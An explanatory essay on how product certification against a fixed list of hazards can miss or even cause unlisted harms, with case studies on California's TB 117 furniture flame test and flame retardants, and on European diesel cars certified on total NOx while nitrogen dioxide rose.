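# Certification against a fixed list of hazards, and the harms the list leaves out

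## How certification against a list works, and what a pass does not say

Certification is a formal statement, by a product's maker or an independent body, that the product meets a stated standard. Such standards apply to toys, cars, furniture and medical tests, and regulators and companies have begun to use them for artificial intelligence (AI). Many of these standards use a fixed list of hazards. A committee or legislature chooses the hazards it thinks important and sets a test and a limit for each, and a product that stays within every limit may be sold. That product can still injure people in ways the list does not test for, and sometimes the steps a maker takes to pass cause the injury.

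A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a substance, a fault or a capability, while harm is the injury or damage that results. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) draw the same distinction in *Safety aspects* (2014), their guide for people who draft safety standards. A listed hazard is one for which a standard sets a test or a limit. An unlisted harm is one that no test or limit in the standard covers, whether or not anyone knows of it.

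### From hazard to certificate

A drafting committee first gathers accident data, recalls, research on health effects, and users' experience of the product, and uses these to decide which hazards to cover. For each hazard, according to the ISO/IEC guide, the drafters should write down the risk to be controlled, a clear performance requirement, and a detailed method for checking that a product meets it. In the guide's example of a braking system, the general worry that a moving machine may not stop in time becomes a stopping distance, in metres, from a speed of 20 km/h, which any inspector can measure.

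ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary of the field, defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of an object according to a procedure. Someone then reviews the results, decides whether the product fulfils the "specified requirements", and issues a statement to that effect. A statement issued by the maker is a "declaration"; "certification" in the strict sense requires an independent body. Everyday speech uses "certification" for both, and the wider sense is more useful here because both documents are based on the same list. A specified requirement is a need or expectation "that is stated", so the definition leaves out anything that nobody thought to state.

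The people who run certification know that the public reads more into a certificate than it covers. The ISO/IEC drafting guide says it is a misunderstanding to take "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, because the word means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm. It recommends that drafters avoid the word where possible and write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

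### The legal effect of a pass

A statement of conformity gets its legal force only from legislation, and the European Union has worked out the mechanism in most detail. EU product laws set "essential requirements", which define the results a product must achieve or the hazards its maker must deal with, but leave the technical solution open. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations to draft a standard that would meet those requirements. Once the Commission has checked this "harmonised" standard and published a reference to it, a product that follows it enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take it to meet the legal requirements that the standard aims to cover. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on these rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), stresses that makers may ignore the standard, but they must then prove by other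 means that they comply. Under some product laws, including those on toys and machinery, following the standard also gives the maker a wider choice of assessment procedure and can remove the need for an outside assessor.

The same test result can create a presumption of conformity in one market but not in another. According to UK government guidance, *Using harmonised standards for placing CE marked products in Great Britain* (2025), a product that follows a European harmonised standard and enters the British market based on its CE mark gets no such presumption under the British rules.

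The presumption also covers only what is on the list. An annex to each harmonised standard usually shows which legal requirements it is meant to cover, and the maker must meet any others without the standard's help. According to the Blue Guide, a maker who applies a harmonised standard must still assess all the product's risks, because some may be ones the standard's drafters did not consider. *Presumption of conformity*, a notice from KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, warns users of standards that official publication does not guarantee complete coverage. Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, grants the presumption only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations".

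On paper, EU law combines a list of hazards with a duty to look for others, but the list is much easier to enforce. An authority can repeat a laboratory test and compare the numbers, whereas it can fault a risk assessment for an omission only if it knows of the hazard the maker missed. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a published standard, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference to it. The objection must be that the standard fails to satisfy the requirements it aims to cover, so the procedure suits a hazard the standard covers badly better than one it doesn't aim to cover.

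### The formal statement, and an invented example

Let *S* be the list of hazards in a standard. For each hazard *i* on the list, let *m<sub>i</sub>* be the value that the prescribed test gives for a product, and *L<sub>i</sub>* the limit. Then:

the product passes if and only if *m<sub>i</sub>* ≤ *L<sub>i</sub>* for every *i* in *S*.

If a hazard *j* is not in *S*, the condition does not include *m<sub>j</sub>*, so the result is the same whether *m<sub>j</sub>* is zero or enormous. A pass therefore logically implies nothing about *j*, though it may give a buyer statistical evidence in either direction. If a cleaner manufacturing process lowers both *m<sub>i</sub>* and *m<sub>j</sub>*, a pass on *i* makes a low *m<sub>j</sub>* more likely. If the cheapest way to lower *m<sub>i</sub>* is to raise *m<sub>j</sub>*, a pass makes a high *m<sub>j</sub>* more likely.

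In a hypothetical bad case, a standard limits substance A to 100 units but does not list substance B. Manufacturers can choose among three materials that do the same job.

| Material | Substance A | Substance B | Cost | Result under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 0 | 1.0 | fails |
| Q | 10 | 600 | 1.1 | passes |
| R | 10 | 5 | 1.6 | passes |

Before the limit takes effect, a maker who chooses materials by price uses P. Afterward, the maker uses Q, the cheapest material that passes. Substance A falls from 500 to 10, which was the purpose of the standard, but substance B rises from 0 to 600. No one has lied or broken a rule, and the maker may never have heard of B.

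Whether the public is worse off depends on how harmful the two substances are. Suppose each unit of A does harm *a* and each unit of B does harm *b*. Material P then does harm 500*a*, and Q does 10*a* + 600*b*. Q is worse when 600*b* exceeds 490*a*, that is, when a unit of B is more than about 0.82 times as harmful as a unit of A. Below that ratio, the limit reduced total harm even though B rose. R does less harm than Q at any ratio, but both carry the same certificate, so a buyer who looks only at the certificate has no reason to pay 1.6 for R when Q costs 1.1. Adding a limit of 100 on B would leave R as the only material that passes, at a cost about 45 per cent above Q's. But before anyone can add that limit, someone has to know about B and have a way to measure it.

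The example assumes that makers choose on cost, that buyers cannot see B, and that the maker of Q faces no penalty under other rules. A general safety duty, which legally requires companies to sell only safe products or to report dangers whether or not a standard lists them, would weaken the last assumption where authorities enforce it. We could just as easily invent materials for which the cheapest way to pass was also the cleanest, so we would need evidence to know how often real markets look like the table.

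### Five reasons why a harm goes unmeasured

Sometimes the people who wrote the list did not know of the hazard. Committees rely on accident records, which miss injuries that develop slowly or that nobody connects with the product. The ISO/IEC guide cautions that a small number of accidents does not necessarily imply a low risk. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from software. Developers had assumed that AI models which only produce text could not carry out projects in several stages. In early 2023 a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of such a model to pursue multi-step plans, which no earlier internal audit had tested for. The fluorinated chemicals in drinking water, one of the later cases, are another hazard that the people who wrote the rules did not know was there.

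A hazard can also be well known but have no accepted test. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) reports that European standards bodies want requirements to be "objectively verifiable". It is hard to write a hazard into such a standard when there is no agreed way to measure it yet. A comparable case is the update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model that passed its evaluations in April 2025.

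In other cases, a maker adds something harmful to a product so that it will pass. For example, furniture makers used flame retardants to pass a flame test, which exposed people to those chemicals.

The invented example is a case of substitution, in which the maker replaces a listed hazard with an unlisted one that does the same job. This happened with children's jewellery and toys after the limits on lead. The ISO/IEC guide covers both substitution and the harm that compliance creates, since it tells drafters to take care that a measure against one risk does not produce another intolerable one. It largely leaves drafters to find the second risk from their own knowledge of the product.

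Finally, a test may measure a hazard only as part of a total. In another invented example, a standard limits the total of A and B to 100, and a maker changes its material from 80 of A and 10 of B to 20 of A and 60 of B. The total falls from 90 to 80, which looks like an improvement, but B has risen sixfold. Something similar happened with diesel cars, which were certified on total nitrogen oxides while one of those oxides, nitrogen dioxide, rose.

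The reasons overlap. A substitute may itself be unstudied, and an unknown harm may become known before any laboratory has a test for it. The reasons are still worth separating because their remedies differ. More research helps when a harm is unknown, but not when the harm is the sum of parts that everyone already knows how to measure.

### The case for fixed lists

A fixed list is still useful. Its tests can be repeated, so two laboratories that follow the same procedure on the same product should get the same result, and a maker who doubts a result can check it. Pouget and Zuhdi describe the European Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It fixes the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, the metrics to record and the thresholds to exceed. A company that reads it knows what it has to do, and an official who enforces it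 has little room for favouritism or arbitrary decisions.

A fixed list also makes the cost of certification predictable. A firm can work out that cost before it designs the product. It could not do so if it had to rule out every possible harm, because the testing would have no natural stopping point and no laboratory could certify that it was complete. Vague duties also bear hardest on small firms. Pouget and Zuhdi cite the EU's data protection regulation, where they argue that unclear law and the resulting costs disproportionately undermined small and medium enterprises. Shared lists also spare exporters from repeating the same test in every country, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* lists this saving among the main benefits for trade.

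A list that limits results can leave the engineering to the people who understand it best. Under what Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, calls performance-based regulation, the authority sets the outcome, such as a maximum level of exhaust emissions, and the firm decides how to achieve it. He notes in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that American administrations of both parties have preferred this approach. But in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* he describes the reasons for this preference as "largely theoretical and conjectural".

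The best reply to critics of lists is that even an incomplete list has all these advantages. A standard that covers the worst known hazards may do most of the good that any standard could do. Manheim and colleagues disagree about AI, arguing that fixed auditing standards for it are "actively harmful" because they multiply, conflict and go out of date within a year or so. They propose a standing board that would keep revising the standards. Much of their argument depends on how fast AI systems change, so it applies less to a standard for brakes or sofa foam.

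### Cheating on a listed hazard

The Volkswagen emissions scandal was a different kind of failure, because the hazard was on the list. American law limited nitrogen oxides in car exhaust, and Volkswagen's on-board computers apparently detected when a car was connected to laboratory monitoring equipment. According to Coglianese, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. He adds in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that the company evaded the standard for seven years, and that regulators caught up only after a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of the cars on the road.

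In 1998 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sued the leading makers of heavy-duty diesel engines over a similar trick, alleging that the engines' on-board computers changed the fuel mix once the trucks had been on the road for a while. The makers disputed that they had installed illegal "defeat devices" but agreed to pay $83 million. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, this was the agency's largest settlement of an enforcement action at the time.

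In the notation above, cheating makes the *m<sub>i</sub>* recorded in the laboratory differ from the *m<sub>i</sub>* that the product produces in use. The remedy is to measure *i* better, with surprise inspections and road tests, and to impose heavier penalties. When the list omits a hazard *j*, the recorded *m<sub>i</sub>* is accurate and the maker may be honest, but measuring *i* more carefully reveals nothing about *j*. Coglianese's use of the term "teaching to the test" varies. His list of pitfalls separates it from evasion and applies it to a firm that satisfies the letter of a rule at the expense of its purpose, but his essay on Volkswagen calls that scandal an example of teaching to the test.

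A hazard can be on the list while its test leaves out some of the people it harms, as happened with early American airbags. The standard covered injury in a crash, and the makers designed airbags that met it. But the mandated test used only dummies the size of an average adult man, and the bags deployed at speeds meant for a body of that size and mass. They protected many people but killed numerous children and small adults in the front seats of cars in otherwise minor accidents. Regulators later required tests with dummies of several sizes.

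## Furniture that passed a flame test and exposed people to flame retardants

In 1972 California passed a law requiring all upholstered furniture sold in the state to be "fire retardant" and left a state bureau to define the term. In 1975 the bureau defined it with a set of flammability tests called Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117). Furniture makers passed the tests mainly by adding chemicals to the foam in their cushions. These chemicals escaped into household dust, and researchers later found them in the blood of nearly all Americans, at higher levels in children than in adults. TB 117 set no limit on the chemicals and did not test for them.

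### A twelve-second flame

TB 117 tested the parts of a sofa separately. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Initial Statement of Reasons* for replacing the standard in 2013, the filling and the cover fabric each had to pass open-flame and cigarette tests. The standard focused mainly on the filling, which had to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. The filling was usually polyurethane foam, which burns readily.

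TB 117 was performance-based and did not require makers to use any chemical, but most of them chose foam treated with flame retardants. Until 2004 the main one was pentaBDE, a commercial mixture of polybrominated diphenyl ethers (PBDEs). According to Betts (2015), in *Hand-Me-Down Hazard*, the United States and Canada used about 46,000 tonnes of it between 1970 and 2004, mostly in furniture. When Heather Stapleton, a chemist at Duke University, tested the cushions of a couch more than two decades old, pentaBDE still made up about 4 per cent of the foam's weight.

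California was the only state with such a standard for household furniture, but many manufacturers built everything they sold in the United States to meet it, to avoid running separate production for one state (Brown, 2012, *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?*). The trade magazine Nonwovens Industry estimated around the time of the 2013 revision that about 80 per cent of furniture sold in the country met TB 117. IKEA instead made a special range of sofas for the standard. Its compliance specialist said in Home Furnishing Business' *Flash Points* that the company could never have sold such a sofa in Europe because of the chemicals in it.

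The bureau enforced TB 117 by testing about 50 products a month, mostly from shops, and could fine a maker or stop sales of a product that failed. "I do not test for chemicals," its chief, Tonya Blood, told a furniture industry meeting in early 2013. Buyers could learn from a sofa's label that it met California's flammability standard, but not how the maker had met it. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Final Statement of Reasons* for the revision, when members of the public asked the bureau to require labels naming the retardants in a sofa, it replied that other state agencies regulated chemicals.

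There was already some reason to suspect harm when the standard was new. In the 1970s, research by the chemist Arlene Blum helped to end the use of another retardant, brominated tris, in children's pyjamas. But the bureau had a mandate to make furniture resist fire, and no one had to show that a chemical was safe before using it to pass the test.

### Dust and blood

PentaBDE does not bond chemically to foam, so it gradually escapes into the air and settles in dust. People then swallow the dust or absorb the chemical through their skin. Young children take in more because they put their hands in their mouths. Eskenazi, Fenster and colleagues (2011), in *A Comparison of PBDE Serum Concentrations in Mexican and Mexican-American Children*, cite an estimate that dust accounts for 77 per cent of the PBDEs in the bodies of one- to five-year-olds.

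Wu, Bennett and colleagues (2015) report in *Polybrominated diphenyl ether serum concentrations in a Californian population of children* that earlier studies had found more PBDEs in house dust in California than in other states or in Europe. In 2008 and 2009, they looked for a link between the dust in individual homes and the blood of the people living there. They wiped a patch of kitchen floor in each home and took blood from 68 young children, 90 parents and 59 older adults. People whose floors had more of the main pentaBDE compounds generally had more of them in their blood. Floor levels and age group together explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the variation in blood levels, depending on the compound, and diet explained some of the rest.

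Eskenazi and colleagues studied how growing up in California affected children's exposure to PBDEs. They measured PBDEs in 264 seven-year-olds of Mexican descent, born and raised in California, and in 283 five-year-olds in the Mexican states where most of the Californian children's mothers came from. The table also includes comparisons from the study by Wu and colleagues and from an earlier study of girls in California and Ohio that Eskenazi and colleagues report. The figures are in nanograms per gram of blood fat and are geometric means, which a few extreme values distort less than they distort ordinary averages. The totals cover different sets of compounds in different studies, so only figures within the same row are comparable.

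| Groups compared | First group | Second group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children in California and children in Mexico | 87.8 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Children in California at seven and their mothers during pregnancy | 85.8 | 25.0 | 3.4 |
| Girls aged six to nine in California and in Ohio | 89.8 | 65.9 | 1.4 |
| Young children in California and parents of young children (one compound, BDE-47) | 61.8 | 20.8 | 3.0 |

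The gap with Mexico held even for children whose mothers had lived in the United States for a year or less when pregnant, which suggests that the children took in most of the chemicals after birth. The children in Mexico had more than twice as much DDE, a breakdown product of the pesticide DDT, which Mexico used until 2000, so the Californian children did not simply have more of every pollutant.

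A comparison between two countries cannot isolate the effect of one furniture standard, because their homes differ in many other ways. Ohio is a closer match for California, and the researchers who studied the girls there suggested that California's flammability law explained the difference. But if most furniture sold in Ohio also met TB 117, the rule partly affected the Ohio girls too, and the ratio of 1.4 probably understates the standard's effect. Betts attributes North America's much higher levels, compared with those in Europe or Asia, largely to manufacturers' efforts to comply with TB 117.

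All these figures measure exposure, and the evidence that the exposure injured people is less direct. Researchers have linked higher PBDE levels to changes in thyroid hormones, longer times to pregnancy and lower IQ in children. Betts summarises several American studies that followed children from birth and found IQ scores 4.5 to 5.5 points lower for each tenfold increase in PBDEs in the body. If that association were causal and applied to exposure at any age, both of which are uncertain, the sevenfold gap between the Californian and Mexican children would correspond to about four or five points. Poorer American households tend to have higher PBDE levels, and poverty itself can lower test scores, so researchers have to separate the two effects statistically. The animal experiments are consistent with the human studies, and van der Schyff, Kalina and colleagues (2023), in *Has Regulatory Action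 Reduced Human Exposure to Flame Retardants?*, call the evidence of harm to brain development strong. The amount of harm pentaBDE did to a child is still much harder to determine than the amount in the child's blood.

### New chemicals for the same test

Great Lakes Chemical Corporation, the only American producer of pentaBDE, stopped making it at the end of 2004, the year the European Union banned it. But TB 117 stayed in force, so furniture makers still needed foam that could pass the flame test, and they turned to other retardants.

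One was Firemaster 550, which Great Lakes had introduced as the replacement. In 2005 the EPA rated its undisclosed ingredients as "low" or "moderate" hazards to human health. Brown found that, for two of the ingredients, the documents behind the rating contained no data on cancer, long-term toxicity, or effects on the nervous system or reproduction, and that the agency had relied on expert judgement. By 2012 researchers had found the two brominated compounds in Firemaster 550 in household dust, sewage sludge and the Arctic, and one estimate was that their concentrations in the environment were doubling every one to two years. Later laboratory and animal studies associated the mixture with obesity, anxiety and developmental problems.

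Another was TDCPP, a chlorinated relative of the tris once used in pyjamas. In 2011, California added it to its Proposition 65 list of chemicals known to cause cancer or reproductive harm (Chemical Insights, 2022). Any business selling a sofa that contained TDCPP then had to warn customers about it, even though manufacturers were using it to comply with another part of the state's law.

Joel Tickner, a professor of environmental health, told Brown that firms often pick a substitute because it resembles the old chemical and will probably keep its useful properties. It may also keep the harmful ones. Some makers of children's jewellery, for example, replaced lead with cadmium. Banning one flame retardant after another, however, would have left in place the flame test that led furniture makers to use them.

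### Whether the test prevented fires

In *Flame Retardants in Furniture*, Blum and Babrauskas argued that TB 117 had not saved many lives. If it had, there would have been a hard choice between fire deaths and chemical exposure. They reviewed the published research and interviewed specialists in fire science, government and industry. The main measure of a fire's severity is its peak heat release rate, the most heat it gives off in a second. They found no measurable difference in this rate between furniture with foam that met TB 117 and furniture with foam that did not. Treated foam also did not delay the peak, which would have given people more time to escape. Fire deaths had not fallen faster in California than in states with no furniture standard.

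They traced the failure to testing the foam without its cover. The test exposes bare foam to a candle-like flame for 12 seconds. In a real fire, the cover fabric usually ignites first, and the flames that reach the foam are many times larger, so foam that passes the test still burns.

Blum had a stake in the argument, having founded the Green Science Policy Institute, which spent eight years campaigning to change the Californian rule. But California's bureau reached much the same view in 2013, citing federal studies that found no significant difference between treated and untreated foams. It added that foam with a relatively low dose of retardant made the damage from a smouldering cigarette worse. That mattered because, of an estimated 50 people a year killed by upholstered furniture fires in California, 44 died in fires related to smoking.

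So TB 117 was also a poor test of its listed hazard. Bare foam could pass while the finished sofa burned much as before, so the standard exposed people to flame retardants while giving them little protection from fire.

### From a flame to a cigarette

In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* published an investigation which found that some claims about the benefits of flame retardants could not be supported. Governor Jerry Brown then directed state agencies to revise the furniture standard. More than 30,000 people and organisations wrote to the bureau in support of its proposal.

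The new standard, TB 117-2013, drops the open-flame test. A technician uses foam and the fabric being tested to build a small mock-up of a seat and back, then places a lit cigarette in the crevice. The sample fails if it is still smouldering after 45 minutes or if the fabric chars too far from the cigarette. A maker whose fabric fails can put a smoulder-resistant barrier between the fabric and the foam. The standard took effect in January 2014 and became compulsory a year later. The bureau exempted high chairs, car seats, changing pads and other children's products, which it judged unlikely to catch fire.

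TB 117-2013 sets no limit on flame retardants either. Makers may still add any legal retardant, but they no longer need one to pass. The bureau first listed better health among the benefits of the change, but in its final reasons it called this a possible "ancillary benefit" and denied that it was the purpose. A separate state law, in force from January 2015, requires a label stating whether the upholstery materials contain added flame retardants. According to Compliance Gate's *California Technical Bulletin 117-2013 (TB 117-2013)*, the label also says that the state knows or strongly suspects that many of these chemicals are harmful.

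### The case for keeping an open flame

Several groups argued that the change would lead to more deaths, and some of them had commercial reasons to say so. The Vinyl Institute, a trade association, presented the new rule to its industry as an example of "bad science" affecting regulation. In its article, the institute argues that the old test, though "not good enough", stopped a match from igniting foam and delayed the growth of a large fire. It calls furniture fires started by open flames a growing problem, and reports that their share of American furniture fires stayed at about 20 per cent while the share started by smoking materials fell from 63 per cent in 1980 to 27 per cent in 2009. But the California bureau reported that furniture fires nationwide had fallen by 80 per cent in about two decades, so a constant share means that the number started by open flames fell too. The institute's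 article also lists pentaBDE, under another name, among three retardants with proven links to health problems, so its defence of retardants does not extend to the one that most sofas had contained.

A better argument came from scientists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory with no retardants to sell. They objected when the bureau moved in 2018 to repeal TB 133, a separate and much tougher test that exposed a whole piece of furniture for a public building to an open flame. According to the California Department of Consumer Affairs' *Final Statement of Reasons* for the repeal, they wrote that protecting furniture against a cigarette can make it more vulnerable to a flame. They also noted that most deaths and injuries occur after a fire has spread beyond the furniture, which a smouldering fire cannot do until it bursts into flame. The American Chemistry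 Council's flame retardant group, which represents producers, made a similar point about how smouldering fires turn into flaming ones.

The bureau and the federal scientists disagreed partly because they looked at fire deaths differently. The bureau classified deaths by what started the fire, which was most often a cigarette. The federal scientists focused on the stage at which a fire kills, and by then even a cigarette fire is in flames. Their argument supports some kind of open-flame test, but it gives little support to the old TB 117, whose treated foam hardly changed how a sofa burned. An open-flame test also does not require hazardous additives. The federal scientists pointed to a commercial fire barrier free of halogens, the group of elements that includes bromine and chlorine. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a company that tests and certifies products, told the bureau in 2013 that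 a barrier over retardant-free foam could delay flashover, the point at which a whole room ignites, to more than 20 minutes. That year the bureau promised a two-year study of barriers with an open-flame test, but in 2018 it said it had no intention of developing a new standard at that time.

Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which regulates consumer goods nationally, also questioned whether the new test was reliable. In *The Feasibility, Benefits and Costs of Adopting TB 117-2013* (2016), they estimated that a standard aimed at smoking materials could address fires that killed about 170 people a year, while small open flames accounted for another 20 deaths and a third of the injuries in the fires they considered. But they knew of no study showing that the test's small mock-ups predicted how real furniture with smoulder-prone fabric would behave, and the standard foam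 and fabric used in the test varied from batch to batch. They advised the Commission not to adopt TB 117-2013 and to end its own work on a furniture rule.

The Commission refused to end that work and told its staff to help California refine the test, according to CPSC's *Upholstered Furniture Flammability; Staff Activities and Recommendation*. Some of the furniture trade also wanted a single national rule without flame retardants, including the Sustainable Furnishings Council, which urged one in its *Statement On Fire Safety* (2020). In December 2020, Congress made TB 117-2013 the federal standard through the COVID-19 Regulatory Relief and Work From Home Safety Act.

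### Exposure after the change

Blood levels of pentaBDE had begun to fall before California changed its test. Betts reports a 2011 study in which 36 pregnant women at a Californian clinic had an average level 39 per cent lower than a similar group three years earlier. The likely cause was the withdrawal of pentaBDE in 2004.

Much less is known about the effects of the 2013 revision. Van der Schyff and colleagues combined 207 studies of flame retardants in breast milk from around the world. North America consistently had the highest PBDE levels. Some of the compounds declined in most regions, while BDE-153, which stays in the body longer, tended to level off. But very few studies had sampled milk after 2013, especially in North America. PBDE levels in breast milk also provide little evidence about exposure to the newer retardants, the ones the 2013 test would have made unnecessary.

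*Chemical exposures from upholstered furniture with various flame retardant technologies* (Davis, Ryan and colleagues, 2021), a study led by UL, measured the flame retardants that new chairs released in a test chamber. The chairs shared one design but came in four versions: untreated foam, foam with an organophosphate retardant mixed in, foam with a retardant chemically built in, and untreated foam under a fibreglass barrier. A machine dropped a weight onto each seat once a minute for 24 hours. The researchers found the organophosphate in the air, in settled dust and on a damp patch that stood in for skin, and calculated that a child would receive about twice an adult's daily dose. They detected no retardants in the foam of the other three versions. The experiment tested only new chairs under artificial use, and the toxicity of many organophosphates is still poorly understood.

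Neither the new test nor the label applies to furniture that people already own. Betts reports an estimate that hundreds of millions of padded items containing flame retardants were in use in the United States in 2015. According to industry sources that Blum cites, furniture has three owners on average, who each keep it for 10 to 15 years. On that estimate, a sofa sold in 2004 could still be in use in the 2040s. Poorer families are likely to keep old sofas longer or to buy them second-hand, when the foam may be crumbling. A pilot scheme in San Francisco offered to replace the foam for $45 to $95 a cushion, but its organisers struggled to extend it to second-hand shops.

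## Diesel cars certified on total nitrogen oxides while nitrogen dioxide rose

European tests of diesel exhaust measure nitrogen dioxide (NO2) only as part of total nitrogen oxides (NOx), whereas California's furniture test did not measure flame retardants at all. NOx consists of NO2 and nitric oxide (NO), both of which engines emit. Since the early 1990s, new cars in Europe have had to meet increasingly strict emission standards (Euro 1, Euro 2 and so on), none of which sets a separate limit for NO2. From about 2000, makers fitted diesel cars with devices that turned some of the NO into NO2. For roughly a decade, NO2 beside Europe's roads tended to rise while total NOx fell.

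### A limit on the street but not on the car

NO2 was a known hazard, and from January 2010 European air quality law limited its annual average concentration to 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air. NO2 is more toxic than nitric oxide. It harms people who inhale it and helps to form ozone and fine particles. Grange, Lewis and colleagues (2017), in *Lower vehicular primary emissions of NO2 in Europe than assumed in policy*, cite an estimate that NO2 caused 72,000 premature deaths in 28 EU countries in 2012. Roadside monitoring stations recorded 94 per cent of the breaches of NO2 limits that European countries reported for 2016.

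National governments had to keep NO2 in the air below one limit, while carmakers had to keep NOx from the exhaust below another. NO2 on a street could therefore exceed the air quality limit even if every car there met the emissions limit. This mismatch mattered more as diesel cars became popular. Their share of new car sales in Europe grew from 14 per cent in 1990 to 53 per cent in 2014, partly because governments encouraged them for their lower fuel use.

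### How the catalyst and the filter work

Diesel exhaust contains plenty of unused oxygen. Majewski, in *Diesel Oxidation Catalyst*, an article on the engineering website DieselNet, explains how a catalyst puts it to use. The exhaust flows over a metal surface to which the oxygen attaches. Carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel reach the surface, react with the oxygen and leave as carbon dioxide and water vapour. This helps a car meet its limits on carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. But the catalyst also promotes a reaction between oxygen and NO:

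2NO + O<sub>2</sub> → 2NO<sub>2</sub>

Engineers want this reaction in a car with a particle filter, because the NO2 from the catalyst burns off trapped soot that would otherwise clog the filter. In burning the soot, the NO2 gives up oxygen and turns back into NO. Kurtenbach, Kleffmann and colleagues (2012), in *Primary NO2 emissions and their impact on air quality in traffic environments*, note that conventional systems make much more NO2 than the soot uses up, so that the filter keeps working even in poor conditions. The surplus leaves through the tailpipe. A newer design cut that surplus by 75 per cent, so a filter did not need all of it, but makers who adopted the design gained nothing in the emissions test.

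Oxidation catalysts came into passenger cars with Euro 3 in 2000, and filters with Euro 5 in 2009. Engineers had already noticed nitrogen dioxide rising as a side effect in underground mines, where diesel machines run in confined air.

The reaction leaves the certified total in milligrams unchanged, because each molecule of NO becomes one molecule of NO2, and emission figures by convention count every NO molecule as if it had the mass of the heavier NO2. The two cars below are invented, but the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre is the real limit for a new diesel car.

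| Illustrative car | Total NOx (mg/km) | Share emitted as NO2 | NO2 (mg/km) | Result against a limit of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 10% | 7.5 | passes |
| B | 75 | 30% | 22.5 | passes |

Car B emits three times as much NO2 as car A and gets the same certificate. NO2 can also rise while total NOx falls, if the NO2 share grows by a larger factor than the total shrinks. Suppose car B replaces an older car that emitted 150 mg/km of NOx, 10 per cent of it as NO2. The total halves but the NO2 share triples, so NO2 rises from 15 mg/km to 22.5.

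### What happened beside the road

Nobody had systematically recorded how the NO2 share of car exhaust changed from one standard to the next, so Grange and colleagues estimated it from roadside air measurements. They used 130 million hourly readings of NOx, NO2 and ozone from 61 European urban areas between 1990 and 2015. Street air also contains NO2 that forms after the exhaust has left the car, when NO reacts with ozone. The researchers therefore filtered the data for conditions in which the ratio of NO2 to NOx in the air was a good guide to the ratio in the exhaust.

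The share was stable at under 10 per cent from 1990 to 1994, then rose to a peak of about 16 per cent in 2010. Average roadside NOx fell from 338 micrograms per cubic metre in 1998 to 228 in 2015, mostly before 2010. NO2 tended to rise from about 1997 to 2009. It then began to fall, although NOx had stopped falling, because the share had levelled off and started to decline, reaching 14.5 per cent by 2015. The pattern was similar in 93 per cent of the urban areas, which suggests a continent-wide cause, such as the technology in new cars.

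The rise fits the spread of diesel cars and oxidation catalysts. Grange and colleagues found the later decline harder to explain, because new diesel cars still had catalysts and by then also had filters. They suggest that trucks had better exhaust treatment, that catalysts made less NO2 as they aged, and that manufacturers were saving money by using less platinum and related metals in the catalysts. Measurements of street air could not show how much each contributed.

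Policymakers had expected a much higher share of nitrogen oxides to be emitted as NO2. One European projection had the share reaching about 25 per cent by 2020 and staying there until 2030, when around 30 monitoring areas would still exceed the NO2 limit. The UK's official figures put it at 23 per cent in 2015. Grange and colleagues calculated that using 23 per cent instead of 14.5 would add an average of 6.6 micrograms per cubic metre to estimated roadside NO2, and as much as 19 on the worst London streets. Forecasters had to assume a share because vehicle tests did not report one. This lack of data had earlier hidden the rise in NO2, and it later made forecasts too pessimistic.

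In *Long-term trends in nitrogen oxides concentrations and on-road vehicle emission factors*, Krecl, Harrison and colleagues (2021) studied one busy street each in Copenhagen, London and Stockholm, using a statistical model to remove the effect of weather. Between 1998 and 2017, NOx on the Copenhagen and Stockholm streets fell by 55 to 60 per cent, but NO2 fell by only 27 to 35 per cent. The NO2 share of emissions rose until 2008 in Copenhagen and 2010 in Stockholm.

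On London's Marylebone Road, NO2 did not fall over those two decades. The share there reached 23 per cent in 2005, after a steep rise between 2002 and 2003. Krecl and colleagues link that rise to a programme that fitted London's buses with catalysts and particle filters, and to extra buses that the city ran as part of its congestion charge. Nearly 1,500 buses used the road each weekday in 2003. The programme was meant to reduce a different pollutant, but it apparently raised NO2 on a street where many people breathed it.

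### The problem shrinks

For *The diminishing importance of nitrogen dioxide emissions from road vehicle exhaust* (2019), Carslaw, Farren and colleagues measured exhaust from passing vehicles in York and London in 2017 and early 2018. They shone infrared and ultraviolet beams across single lanes to measure NO and NO2 separately in each vehicle's plume, and identified the vehicles from their number plates. The table gives their averages for diesel cars in grams per kilogram of fuel, with shares calculated from those averages.

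| Standard the diesel car met | NOx | NO2 | NO2 share | Cars measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 2 | 20.9 | 1.5 | 7% | 42 |
| Euro 3 | 19.8 | 2.7 | 14% | 1,028 |
| Euro 4 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 20% | 2,639 |
| Euro 5 | 17.2 | 2.7 | 16% | 5,255 |
| Euro 6 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 24% | 3,735 |

Diesel cars' NOx emissions fell by almost a quarter from Euro 2 to Euro 4, while their NO2 emissions more than doubled. The Euro 2 figures come from only 42 cars. The table may overstate the rise in NO2, because older cars have usually covered more miles, and diesel cars emit less NO2 as their mileage grows. On one London hill, NO2 made up 25.5 per cent of NOx emissions from Euro 5 diesel cars in 2013 and 15.6 per cent five years later.

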